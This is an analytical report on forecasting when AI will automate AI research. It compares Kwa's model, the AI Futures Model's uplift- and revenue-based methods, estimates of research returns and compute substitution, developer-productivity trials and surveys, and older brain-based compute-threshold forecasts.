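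### How sensitive the 2032 date is

The date depends most on $\beta$ and on how slowly automation proceeds. Even with $\beta$ at 0.9, the median is only 2034. Kwa finds that slow automation alone delays the median to 2036 only if $1/v$ is above about 3.6. At that value, AI needs a 37-fold increase in effective compute to go from automating half of the tasks to automating 73%. Dates after 2036 require both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns.

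Labour's share matters surprisingly little, because chips and automated labour both grow so fast that research speeds up whichever of them gets more weight. For the same reason, Kwa thinks his choice of Cobb-Douglas is harmless. The ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold before 99% automation, and it hardly changes in simulations that reach that point around 2034.

Kwa concludes from this model and several variations on the AI Futures Model that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

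Lifland welcomed the simpler approach but thought the model seemed implausibly confident in 99% automation before 2040. Kwa agreed that his overall views were more uncertain than the model's output. Lifland also noted that the labour-to-compute ratio doesn't stay within a factor of 100 in the AI Futures Model, where AI can take over coding completely and human coders no longer limit labour. He accepted Cobb-Douglas as a reasonable approximation for a model without full automation. The earlier table supports both Lifland and Kwa, since the two forms stay close up to a 100-fold imbalance and then diverge quickly.

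Lifland's complaint about confidence seems right. The simulations vary the parameters but not the equations, and they fix today's software growth at 5-fold a year, although published estimates differ a lot. With 3.5-fold, the figure that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker prefer, the hand calculation reaches 99% automation almost a year later. The bigger risk is the assumption that $f$ follows an S-shaped curve, in which each further step in effective compute removes the same fraction of the work that humans still do. Going from 99% to 99.9% is then about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. If the last tasks are unlike the others, say because they depend on judgement that nobody knows how to train, the curve will flatten early, and fitting $v$ to today's automation won't reveal this in advance. Kwa can't test the model on the past either, because AI did hardly any AI research before 2025.

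### Estimates of the return to research

Researchers cannot observe $\beta$ directly, but they can estimate it from growth rates. They divide the logarithmic growth rate of software efficiency by that of research inputs to get the return to research, which is $(\alpha+\zeta)/\beta$ in Kwa's notation. If the return is 1, a company that doubles all its inputs eventually doubles its software efficiency.

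Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, applied this to OpenAI in the years after ChatGPT's release. Its compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold. The two inputs together grew 3.2-fold when weighted by their shares of the research budget, about two-thirds for compute and one-third for staff. Software efficiency grew about 3-fold, so the return is just under 1. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also find a return of about 1.

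The middle of Kwa's ranges implies a return of 1.4. The difference comes almost entirely from how fast one thinks software improves. If software efficiency grew 5-fold a year and not 3-fold, Ho and Whitfill's own inputs would give 1.4 as well. A return of 1 would put Kwa's $\beta$ at about 0.9 and his date for 99% automation at around 2034. (The AI Futures Project's lower $\beta$ isn't directly comparable, because its model shrinks both inputs before it combines them.)

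The inputs are uncertain too. OpenAI also benefits from ideas that academics and other companies develop, and academic research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI. Counting academic research as an input would lower the growth of inputs and raise the estimated return. When Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers as the input, their central estimates of the return were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but the intervals were very wide.

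If AI labour could replace every other research input, a return above 1 would be enough for self-sustaining progress. If compute is fixed and the inputs combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, the return must be multiplied by labour's share, which is a third. Ho and Whitfill find that this adjustment lowers all their estimates below 1.

Cunningham and colleagues express the same question as a threshold that companies could measure. One more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index takes roughly 15% more effective compute. With a return of 1, a company needs 15% more research effort to get that increase from better software alone. If each one-point improvement in its models raised the company's research effort by more than 15%, progress would accelerate without further growth in staff or chips. Cunningham and colleagues used Anthropic staff's reports of their own productivity to calculate an increase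 of about 9% per point since early 2025, and they think even this is probably too high. They expect the figure to rise as models improve, so they don't rule out an acceleration soon.

AI may also speed up some parts of research but not others. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute. If AI reduces the compute needed for one of them by a factor of 100, training as a whole still needs about half as much compute as before, and further work on that process saves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind, in which AI quickly improves whatever is easy to check and progress then stalls until the other parts improve.

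### Whether labour can replace compute

The ceilings in the CES table depend on $\rho$. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the most direct attempt to measure it, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over those years compute became far cheaper relative to researchers. If the companies responded by using many more chips per researcher, the two inputs must replace each other fairly easily, but if they barely changed the ratio, they need both.

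The result is an elasticity of substitution, which equals $1/(1-\rho)$. It is 1 for Cobb-Douglas, higher when the inputs are substitutes and lower when they are complements. Whitfill and Wu's basic version gave 2.58, so labour could largely replace compute. They then replaced the amount of compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Such experiments need more compute as the models grow. This version gave −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically no different from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

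If AI replaces human researchers, the basic version allows a runaway without new chips as long as the return to research is above 1. The other version allows one only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, meaning that $\beta$ is negative. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative $\beta$ fairly implausible, since human researchers alone would then be enough to cause a runaway.

Neither estimate is very reliable. Both come from 27 data points, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. This keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so a method that relies on changes in the mix of inputs can reveal little about their effect. In the basic version, calculating the price of compute another way lowered the elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89,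 which makes the inputs weak complements. The AI Futures Project chose a similar value by judgement, since its $\rho$ of −0.15 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.87. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

Without good data from AI companies, some people have borrowed values of $\rho$ from the rest of the economy. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports that economists' estimates range from −1.2 to −0.15. With equal weights, even −0.15 caps software progress at about 100 times its present speed, and most of the estimates cap it below ten times.

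Forethought argues that AI research is less constrained than this suggests. Economists usually measure what happens when a firm adds workers for a short time. AI would also supply smarter and faster workers, who could reorganise the research process around scarce compute. More efficient algorithms also let a company run more experiments on the same chips. If near-frontier experiments were essential, progress should have slowed over the past decade, because training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so fewer such experiments were possible. Forethought's best guess for $\rho$ is between −0.2 and 0. It gives a 10% to 40% chance that AI could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

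The historical argument is the strongest of these, and it counts against the claim that labour is useless without frontier-sized experiments. It is weaker evidence about labour in general, because companies added chips very quickly over the same decade, including chips for smaller experiments.

An experiment could settle much of this. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. As a cheap substitute, Cunningham and colleagues propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

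### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

Compute could also limit software progress if the best algorithms save compute only in very large training runs. A company with a fixed number of chips then couldn't benefit from those algorithms, however much research it did. The research equation leaves out this limit because it uses one number for software efficiency in training runs of every size.

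In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest article for Epoch AI, Josephson (2025) divides algorithmic improvements into those that help at any scale and those that need a lot of compute to be useful. His team added several of the first kind to a small language model with 165 million parameters, and together they cut the compute needed by about 3.5-fold. By contrast, the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, cuts it by 10- to 50-fold at large scale. Josephson estimates that the second kind accounts for perhaps 99% of the gains so far.

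He illustrates the difference with multi-query attention, a technique that reduces a model's memory use. Its inventors tested it in 2019 on models too small to be short of memory, so it didn't look very useful. It became important as models grew. An AI researcher restricted to small experiments might well have discarded it.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reached a similar conclusion by trying to account for an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, its experiments and a survey of other studies could explain less than a 100-fold gain. The researchers found the rest by comparing transformers with the older LSTM design at different sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from 8-fold to 29-fold in their experiments, and they estimated from fitted curves that it was about 77-fold for the largest models of 2017.

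Extrapolated to 2023, the innovations studied together give a 3,360-fold gain. The switch to transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more training data account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Both save more compute as training runs get bigger.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the amount of training compute. Millions of AI researchers might then find excellent algorithms within weeks, but the company would have to wait years for enough chips to use them. In a less extreme case, software progress would slow along with compute growth even if labour could replace experiments perfectly. This is a separate reason to expect horizon growth to fall roughly in step with compute growth, a result Whitfill and colleagues derived from a shortage of experiments. Kwa's model includes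 no such limit, so his forecast may be too optimistic about the years after 2029, when he expects compute growth to slow.

But two innovations are weak evidence of what the next ones will be like. The largest models in the scaling experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are extrapolated a very long way. Both studies also measured only pre-training. Since 2024, much of the progress has come from reinforcement learning and better training data, and nobody has published comparable measurements of how those gains change with scale.

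## Coding speed-ups as feedback and as a replacement for the horizon

AI adds to research effort partly by taking over coding, so a forecasting model that includes this feedback has to convert AI capability into an amount of coding labour. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project used this conversion only to estimate how much AI would speed up progress before the automated coder arrives. In August 2026, the group also began using coding uplift to forecast when the automated coder will arrive, and gave uplift more weight than the time horizon.

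### From capability to coding labour

The AI Futures Model divides a company's coding into many tasks of different difficulty. AI can do a task once effective compute $E$ reaches the level that the task requires. The share of tasks that AI can do, $f$, follows an S-shaped curve until it reaches 100%:

$$f = 1.05\,\sigma\big(v\,[\ln E - \ln E_{\text{mid}}]\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ and $v$ mean the same as in Kwa's model, and $E_{\text{mid}}$ is the effective compute at the middle of the curve. The 1.05 is the curve's ceiling. If it were exactly 1, as in Kwa's model, people would always be better than AI at some important coding tasks, which the AI Futures Project considers unrealistic.

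The height of the ceiling is a guess, but it can greatly change the forecast date. With $v$ in the middle of Kwa's range, effective compute must grow about 5,000-fold from the midpoint to reach full automation if the ceiling is 105%, but about 500,000-fold if it is 101%. At Kwa's growth rates, the difference is almost two years. In the horizon-based version of the model, the required horizon determines when $f$ reaches 100%, so the ceiling mainly affects how fast AI takes over coding before then.

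AI does not do a task at unlimited speed as soon as it can do it at all. It starts at a certain efficiency and gets more efficient as effective compute grows. The company spreads its human coders and the chips that run its coding agents over the tasks in the best way it can. If $G_i$ is the labour that goes into task $i$, from people and AI together, total coding labour is

$$L = \left(\int_0^1 G_i^{-2}\,di\right)^{-1/2}$$

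The exponent of −2 means that doing more of one task makes up only slightly for doing less of another. If AI takes over 90% of the tasks, the human coders concentrate on the remaining 10%, which then get ten times as much labour as before. If AI also supplies ten times the old amount of labour on its own tasks, total coding labour is ten times as high. If AI supplies an unlimited amount, the formula puts total coding labour at 32 times the old level. With no substitution at all, which is Kwa's assumption, it would stay at ten times however much more the AI did.

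### Research taste

A company whose AI does all the coding can implement experiments quickly, but it still needs research taste to choose them and interpret the results. In the AI Futures Model, a company with twice the taste gets twice as much research from the same coders and chips.

The model measures AI taste on a human scale. By default, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher, and taste follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. AI moves steadily up the human scale as the logarithm of effective compute grows, and it replaces the researchers it surpasses. The company's taste is the average over the AI and the remaining researchers.

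As a result, AI taste adds little at first. On these figures, an AI with the taste of the median researcher raises the company's average by about 12%, because it improves on only the weaker half of researchers. An AI at the 99.9th percentile raises the average about 3.4-fold.

According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, three things determine how long a company takes to get from the automated coder to the superhuman AI researcher: how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AI's research taste already is when coding is automated, and how fast that taste improves. The speed-up depends heavily on experiment compute, and forecasters know little about the other two. In August 2026, Lifland's median for the rate at which taste improves was 2.3 on the model's scale, up from 2.1, while Kokotajlo used 3.

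The human scale also may not extend beyond humans. A researcher nine standard deviations above the median would have roughly 50 times the median researcher's taste, and no known researcher has that much. The model limits taste for this reason, but the limit is also a guess. Averaging probably undervalues the best people at a company, who often set the direction for everyone else.

There is some direct evidence on AI taste. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test on 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction. Various Claude models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the proposal was better than the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the comparisons and Claude Mythos Preview 64%. Anthropic picked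 moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so the improvement between models is more informative than the 64%, which does not show that the model has better judgement than the staff.

In another experiment, Anthropic had a group of agents work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 hours of combined working time, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. The task was also to improve a numerical score, a kind of work AI was already good at.

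AI does worse when there is no such number. Baig, Joren and Benton built a benchmark of 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked models which proposal in each pair experienced researchers would prefer. They estimate that an experienced researcher would be right 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By contrast, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on taste tasks with checkable answers.

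If taste is a separate skill from coding, these results suggest that coding could be automated well before research is. Kwa doubts that the two skills are so separate. In his METR note, he treats the early stages of taste as continuous with the planning that any large coding project needs, and his model has no term for taste.

### Why a large coding uplift speeds up progress only a little

Suppose AI automates 90% of research tasks and the remaining 10% limit the pace. Labour is then ten times as productive. If research output rises with labour to the power of 0.25, it grows by a factor of $10^{0.25}$, or 1.8. Some AI progress also comes from bigger training runs, which this labour does nothing for. If better software accounts for two-thirds of progress, the total speeds up by

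$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1.8 + \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 1.5$$

A tenfold gain in labour has become a 50% gain in progress.

Greenblatt does a similar calculation in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, with an exponent of 0.55. But he measures labour as serial acceleration, meaning how much faster everyone at the company would have to work without AI to be as productive as they are with it. Hiring ten times as many people raises output much less than making everyone ten times as fast, because people get in each other's way and some steps have to wait for others. If ten times the staff is equivalent to about 3.2 times the speed, as in the AI Futures Model's square-root rule, Greenblatt's exponent gives a 1.9-fold increase in research output, nearly the same as the 1.8 above.

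On Greenblatt's figures, a fourfold serial acceleration would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast, and doubling the pace of progress would take about a 5.3-fold acceleration. He understands that the figure for doubling would be about eightfold under the AI Futures Model. Anthropic has written that doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it observes. Taken literally, and using a survey figure of fourfold uplift, that means a 40-fold acceleration, and Greenblatt is very sceptical that so much acceleration would only double the pace. He also considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. With those, a fourfold acceleration makes progress between 1.3 and 2.1 times as fast, so even a precise measurement of uplift would leave its effect on progress quite uncertain.

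### Experiments and surveys

The most careful measurements come from METR's randomised trials. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they wanted to do on their own projects, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together did more than 800 tasks. This time AI cut the time per task by 18% for the original group (an uplift of 1.22) and by 4% for the new one (an uplift of 1.04), though both confidence intervals include no effect.

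METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers would not take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and the pay had fallen from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, which are the tasks where AI helps most. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble recording how long each task took. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates an overall speed-up of 6%, or about 20% after a deliberately generous correction for the missing people and tasks. That is still far below what developers report, although the trial ended before the stronger models of 2026 and did not cover AI companies.

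Surveys reach those companies more easily, but they measure what people believe about their speed-ups. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew how badly the developers in the first trial had misjudged their gains. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

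The gap between speed and value arises because people change what they work on. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes for a class of errors. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have spent that long on them, so the company did not gain four years of the work it would otherwise have done. Greenblatt thinks that people who compare their current work with doing the same work by hand might report a speed-up of 3 to 20 times, when the true productivity gain is about 1.6 times.

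This problem has probably affected Anthropic's staff surveys. wunan pointed on LessWrong to the November 2025 survey for Claude Opus 4.5, in which power users reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3. Fewer than 20 people took part. In March 2026, 130 research staff gave a median of about 4 for Mythos Preview. The question covered projects they would have worked on regardless, which should reduce the bias, but Anthropic still expects that the true figure was somewhat lower. METR reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report and found that its survey provided little evidence because of the small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no.

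In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Greenblatt estimated that AI made engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times as fast by April. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, he raised the engineering estimate to about 1.75 and put the speed-up for all research labour at 1.55. Under his formula, that labour speed-up makes progress about 1.2 times as fast. These are guesses by one well-informed outsider, who has low confidence in them. He also wrote that if the fourfold figure were true, his median for the arrival of the automated coder would move from four years away to about 1.3 years away.

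### What eight times as much code implies

Code output is easier to count than productivity. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. Kwa (2026) asked how much more research an eightfold increase in code could represent.

Assume that a researcher used to spend half of the working day on code, and that AI helps with nothing else. In a Cobb-Douglas function, if code output rises by a factor of $M$, the value of the researcher's work rises by

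$$U = M^{0.5} = \sqrt{8} \approx 2.8$$

The answer hardly depends on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as thinking and planning. The table gives some of Kwa's results for different elasticities of substitution.

| Elasticity | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
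| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers move their time elsewhere when coding gets fast. Output can then rise eightfold only if AI makes coding enormously faster, which frees a lot of time. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time on it, and a modest speed-up is enough to explain the eightfold rise. The two effects almost cancel, partly because eightfold happens to be close to the rise at which they cancel best, about 7.4-fold. Strong bottlenecks also look unlikely, because in the table they imply that researchers spend only 3.5% of their time on code, and Anthropic's researchers surely spend more.

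The estimate falls if AI mostly speeds up less important code. When Kwa splits code into low-stakes and high-stakes and assumes a much smaller speed-up for high-stakes code, his estimate is between 2.3 and 2.7. AI-written code may also be longer than human-written code that does the same thing. In METR's first trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI (interval 1.2 to 2.6). Correcting for this lowers the range to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa's central estimate for coding agents alone is about 2.5, and any help from AI with other work would raise it.

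Others at METR disagree with him, and the calculation assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research. If they write code because it has become fun, or build dashboards that nobody needs, the eightfold rise implies a much smaller uplift. For example, if AI code is 1.5 times as long as human code and half of it is nearly worthless, useful output has grown only 2.7-fold and the uplift is 1.6, almost exactly Greenblatt's estimate.

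Outside Anthropic, Epoch AI examined the work of 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex repository. AI judges estimated how long each change would take an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors produced more than an estimated 24 hours' worth of work on 8% of their working days, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because people without AI would build less or build differently.

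Most of these estimates put uplift at leading companies in mid-2026 between 1.5 and 3. The surveys that gave estimates of 4 are the least trustworthy, and the trials that gave estimates near 1 are out of date.

### Extrapolating uplift to the automated coder

Lifland and colleagues nevertheless prefer uplift to the time horizon for dating the automated coder, mainly because the target is clearer. Estimates of the required horizon run from about a month to 125 years, a factor of 1,500, while Kokotajlo puts the required uplift at 20x and the full AI Futures Model gives a median of 32x. They also expect uplift to follow something closer to an exponential trend in capability, so the forecast depends less on the disputed assumption that each doubling comes faster than the last. They concede that the horizon is easier to measure.

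Their simple version has three parameters. With no help from AI, uplift is 1, so AI's contribution is uplift minus 1. The model assumes that this contribution grows exponentially:

$$U(t) - 1 = (U_0 - 1) \times 2^{t/D}$$

$U_0$ is uplift today and $D$ is the doubling time. Solving for the date at which uplift reaches the required level $U_{\text{AC}}$ gives

$$t = D \times \log_2 \frac{U_{\text{AC}} - 1}{U_0 - 1}$$

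Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. AI's contribution, which is the uplift minus 1, then has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028.

The doubling time comes largely from Anthropic's surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. AI's contribution, which is the uplift minus one, grew 12-fold from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Part of the rise came from Mythos Preview, which was above the company's long-term trend in capability. Correcting for that gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months because Lifland and Greenblatt believed growth was slower.

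The group argues that a constant bias in the surveys would have little effect on the growth rate. If staff always report three times AI's true contribution, the doubling time is still correct. But the bias may well have grown, because as agents improve, people use them for more work they would never have done by hand, which inflates their answers. The surveys also differed greatly in size, so some of the rise could come from differences in who answered.

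Other evidence gives a range of doubling times for AI's contribution, meaning the speed-up minus one. Greenblatt estimated an engineering speed-up of 1.4 at the start of 2026 and 1.6 in April, which implies a doubling time of about five months. METR's respondents thought their uplift in value had risen from 1.3 to 2 in the year to March 2026, which implies seven months. They expected 2.5 a year later, which would lengthen the doubling time to 20 months. Anthropic's code output was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, then 5.8 times and 8 times in the next two quarters. Under Kwa's square-root rule, AI's contribution doubled every 3.6 months over that half-year, but most of the growth came in the first three months.

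The next table starts from Kokotajlo's values in August 2026 and changes one at a time.

| Change | Months to the automated coder | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Required uplift 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time 7 months | 30 | February 2029 |
| Uplift today 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today 1.04 | 44 | Spring 2030 |

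Within these ranges, the required uplift matters less than the other two parameters, but the uncertainty has partly moved to the current uplift. AI's contribution is 75 times as large at an uplift of 4 as at 1.04. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the lower result of METR's later trial, as something like a lower bound, and it deserves less weight than the other values. Still, the method depends on the current uplift, which no one has measured well. Measuring it may get harder, since METR already has trouble finding developers who are willing to work without AI.

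The full AI Futures Model uses the same kind of evidence but is more complex. The modellers choose the overall shape of the automation curve, then use today's uplift and its growth rate to set two of its features. The resulting curve gives the effective compute at which AI automates all coding. Uplift grows faster near the end because the curve has a ceiling above 100% and reaches full automation at a finite level of effective compute. AI's help with research also brings the later doublings forward, while slower growth in chips or staff would delay them.

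So the ceiling, which had little influence on the date in the horizon-based version, now affects it directly. If coding has a long tail of hard tasks, uplift could grow quickly for another year and then stall. Halstead raises the related possibility that companies may find AI held back by poor judgement or untrustworthy behaviour rather than by technical skill. Such problems already reduce uplift, but if they ease more slowly than skill improves, extrapolating the past trend will overstate future growth.

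### Revenue as a third method

The group's other new method uses the revenue of the leading AI developer. They fit an exponential relation between revenue and the ECI, guess how much revenue a company would have when it reached the automated coder, and find the corresponding ECI score. So far, revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 ECI points. Since the ECI was rising 15 points a year in August 2026, an unadjusted extrapolation implies that revenue would grow about tenfold a year.

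The group expects slower growth and uses medians of five- to sevenfold. Because revenue is tied to capability rather than to the date, the forecast changes if data centre construction slows or AI speeds up research. A simpler extrapolation in the December 2025 announcement did not tie revenue to capability. It started from about $20 billion for the leading companies, growing 4.1-fold a year, and reached $100 trillion around the end of 2031.

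Revenue measures what customers actually pay, which neither METR's tasks nor a staff survey does. But it depends on much besides capability. A company can raise revenue by using more of its chips to serve customers, or by charging more. Readers of the AI Futures Project pointed out that competition could hold revenue down even as models improved, and that some revenue in 2026 came from pilot projects and from deals in which suppliers finance their own customers. Customers also pay for many things other than coding.

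The required revenue is the weakest part. No company has had an automated coder, and there is no obvious reason one should arrive at any particular level of revenue. If revenue grows fivefold a year, a tenfold error in the required revenue moves the date by 17 months.

### How independent the three methods are

With Kokotajlo's guesses for the parameters, the horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave nearly the same date for the automated coder. He took this as some reason for more confidence, since he had made the guesses without working out what dates they implied. Lifland and colleagues called the agreement somewhat encouraging.

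The three methods use different data, drawn from tests of AI agents, engineers' opinions and company accounts, so a mistake in METR's human timings would not affect Anthropic's sales figures. But all three estimate only how much effective compute the automated coder needs. The date when a company will have that much comes from the same model each time, with the same projections for chips and staff, which as of August the group had not updated since December. If those projections are wrong, all three dates are wrong. The recent data are also linked, because an unusually strong model such as Mythos Preview raises measured horizons, reported uplift and revenue within a few months of each other.

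The judgements are even less independent. Each method needs a threshold that nobody can observe, and the same person chooses all three. Someone who feels that coding automation is about two years away will tend to favour a one-year horizon, a 20-fold uplift and a revenue threshold that seems reachable by then. The group acknowledges that its members could have been biased this way without noticing. They tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but Lifland saw the simple uplift model's output before he set his uplift values.

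The forecasters' disagreement also suggests that the three methods don't pin down the date. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's overall median for the automated coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030, although they had the same model and the same evidence. Some of the gap comes from adjustments they make outside the model, such as Lifland's allowance for unknown mistakes. Lifland and colleagues reported that by November, after METR had estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress, all three forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

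In a better test, a different forecaster would use each method and choose its threshold without knowing the dates the others forecast. Better measurements of uplift would help even more. METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed and survey managers or people who study productivity, who may judge the gains more accurately than the engineers using the tools.

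## Horizon-based and compute-threshold forecasts compared

Forecasters can use time horizons, coding uplift or revenue to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs. The older compute-threshold models instead fix this requirement in advance, usually by comparison with the human brain, and then estimate when developers could afford it.

### Requirements based on the brain

The best-known forecast of this kind is the biological anchors report, which Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). She asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Epoch AI's summary, she first estimated how much compute the training would take with 2020 algorithms, then when someone would be able and willing to pay for it.

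It isn't obvious what counts as the compute that "trained" the human brain, so Cotra used six interpretations, or anchors.

| Anchor | Assumption | Median requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much compute as a brain performs from birth to age 32 | $10^{28}$ |
| Neural network, short feedback | A network that runs on as much compute as a brain gets feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | $10^{32}$ |
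| Genome | The network runs on as much compute as a brain but has only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | $10^{33}$ |
| Neural network, medium feedback | Feedback comes after 17 minutes to 12 days | $3 \times 10^{34}$ |
| Neural network, long feedback | Feedback comes after 12 days to 32 years | $10^{37}$ |
| Evolution | Training takes as much compute as all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | $10^{41}$ |

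For the neural network anchors, Cotra estimated how many parameters a brain-sized network would have and how many pieces of feedback it would need to learn from. She then multiplied by the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change has made the network better or worse, which she called the effective horizon length. This is different from METR's time horizon. It could be anything from one second to a billion seconds, and she considered it the largest uncertainty in the report.

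She gave the three neural network anchors a combined 65% of the weight, the genome and evolution anchors 10% each, and the lifetime anchor 5%. She reserved the last 10% for the possibility that all six were far too low. The result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) kept a brain-based requirement of about $10^{36}$ FLOP but let AI speed up progress toward it. According to Coefficient Giving, Davidson guessed that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. In the model, as AI takes over more tasks, research on chips and algorithms speeds up and companies spend more. Going from 20% to 100% then takes a median of three years.

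Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) extends the same idea to the whole economy. It takes a requirement of $10^{36.5}$ FLOP from Cotra's report, with a range of $10^{33}$ to $10^{41}$. By default, AI can do 10% of economic tasks until effective compute reaches about $10^{30.5}$ FLOP, and each tenfold increase after that adds about 15 percentage points. In the model, an imaginary planner decides how much of the world's output to invest in AI to maximise people's consumption over time.

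Epoch AI copied Cotra's compute requirement into GATE, but her number assumes the algorithms of 2020, while GATE measures software efficiency relative to 2025. If software efficiency tripled each year between 2020 and 2025, GATE's requirement is about 240 times as high as the one Cotra meant.

In 2023, Epoch AI based a compute threshold on scaling laws instead of the brain. Scaling laws predict how closely a model's text will match human text for a given amount of training compute. The threshold is the compute at which a judge would have to read something like a whole scientific paper, or several, to tell the model's work from an expert's. This avoids guessing how the brain works, but the modellers still had to guess what length of text to require. Their 80% interval ran from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens.

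### What the newer models kept

The AI Futures Model and Kwa's model reuse most of these components, including effective compute, a version of Jones's equation and an automated share of work that rises with effective compute. GATE's software equation has the same form but uses research spending in place of separate inputs for labour and experiment compute.

The AI Futures Model differs from Davidson's model mainly in extrapolating the requirement for full automation from current AI systems instead of from the brain. It also uses today's measured uplift to help set the shape of the automation curve, which in Davidson's model depends on the guessed factor of 10,000. Kwa sets no such requirement.

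The newer AI Futures Model covers only software research, leaving out the research on better chips and investment from a growing economy that Davidson and Epoch AI include. This omission probably matters little before coding is automated, since chips take years to design and manufacture. Lifland thinks automated chip research and production could make a substantial difference within about a year after that, so he expects somewhat faster progress at that stage than his model predicts.

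### The forecasts side by side

The table gives each model's forecast at publication, except for Epoch AI's scaling-law model, whose date includes revisions up to January 2024. The AI Futures Project reports the dates for the Full Takeoff Model and GATE.

| Model | Published | Milestone | Median or central date | Main driver of the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 2020 | AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution | 2050 | Brain-based requirement and slow growth in effective compute |
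| Full Takeoff Model | 2023 | AI that can do all cognitive tasks | 2040 | Brain-based requirement, with AI speeding up research |
| Epoch AI's scaling-law model | 2023, later revised | Transformative AI | 2029 | Length of text that must pass as an expert's |
| GATE | March 2025 | AI that can do all economic tasks | 2034 | Brain-based requirement and very high investment |
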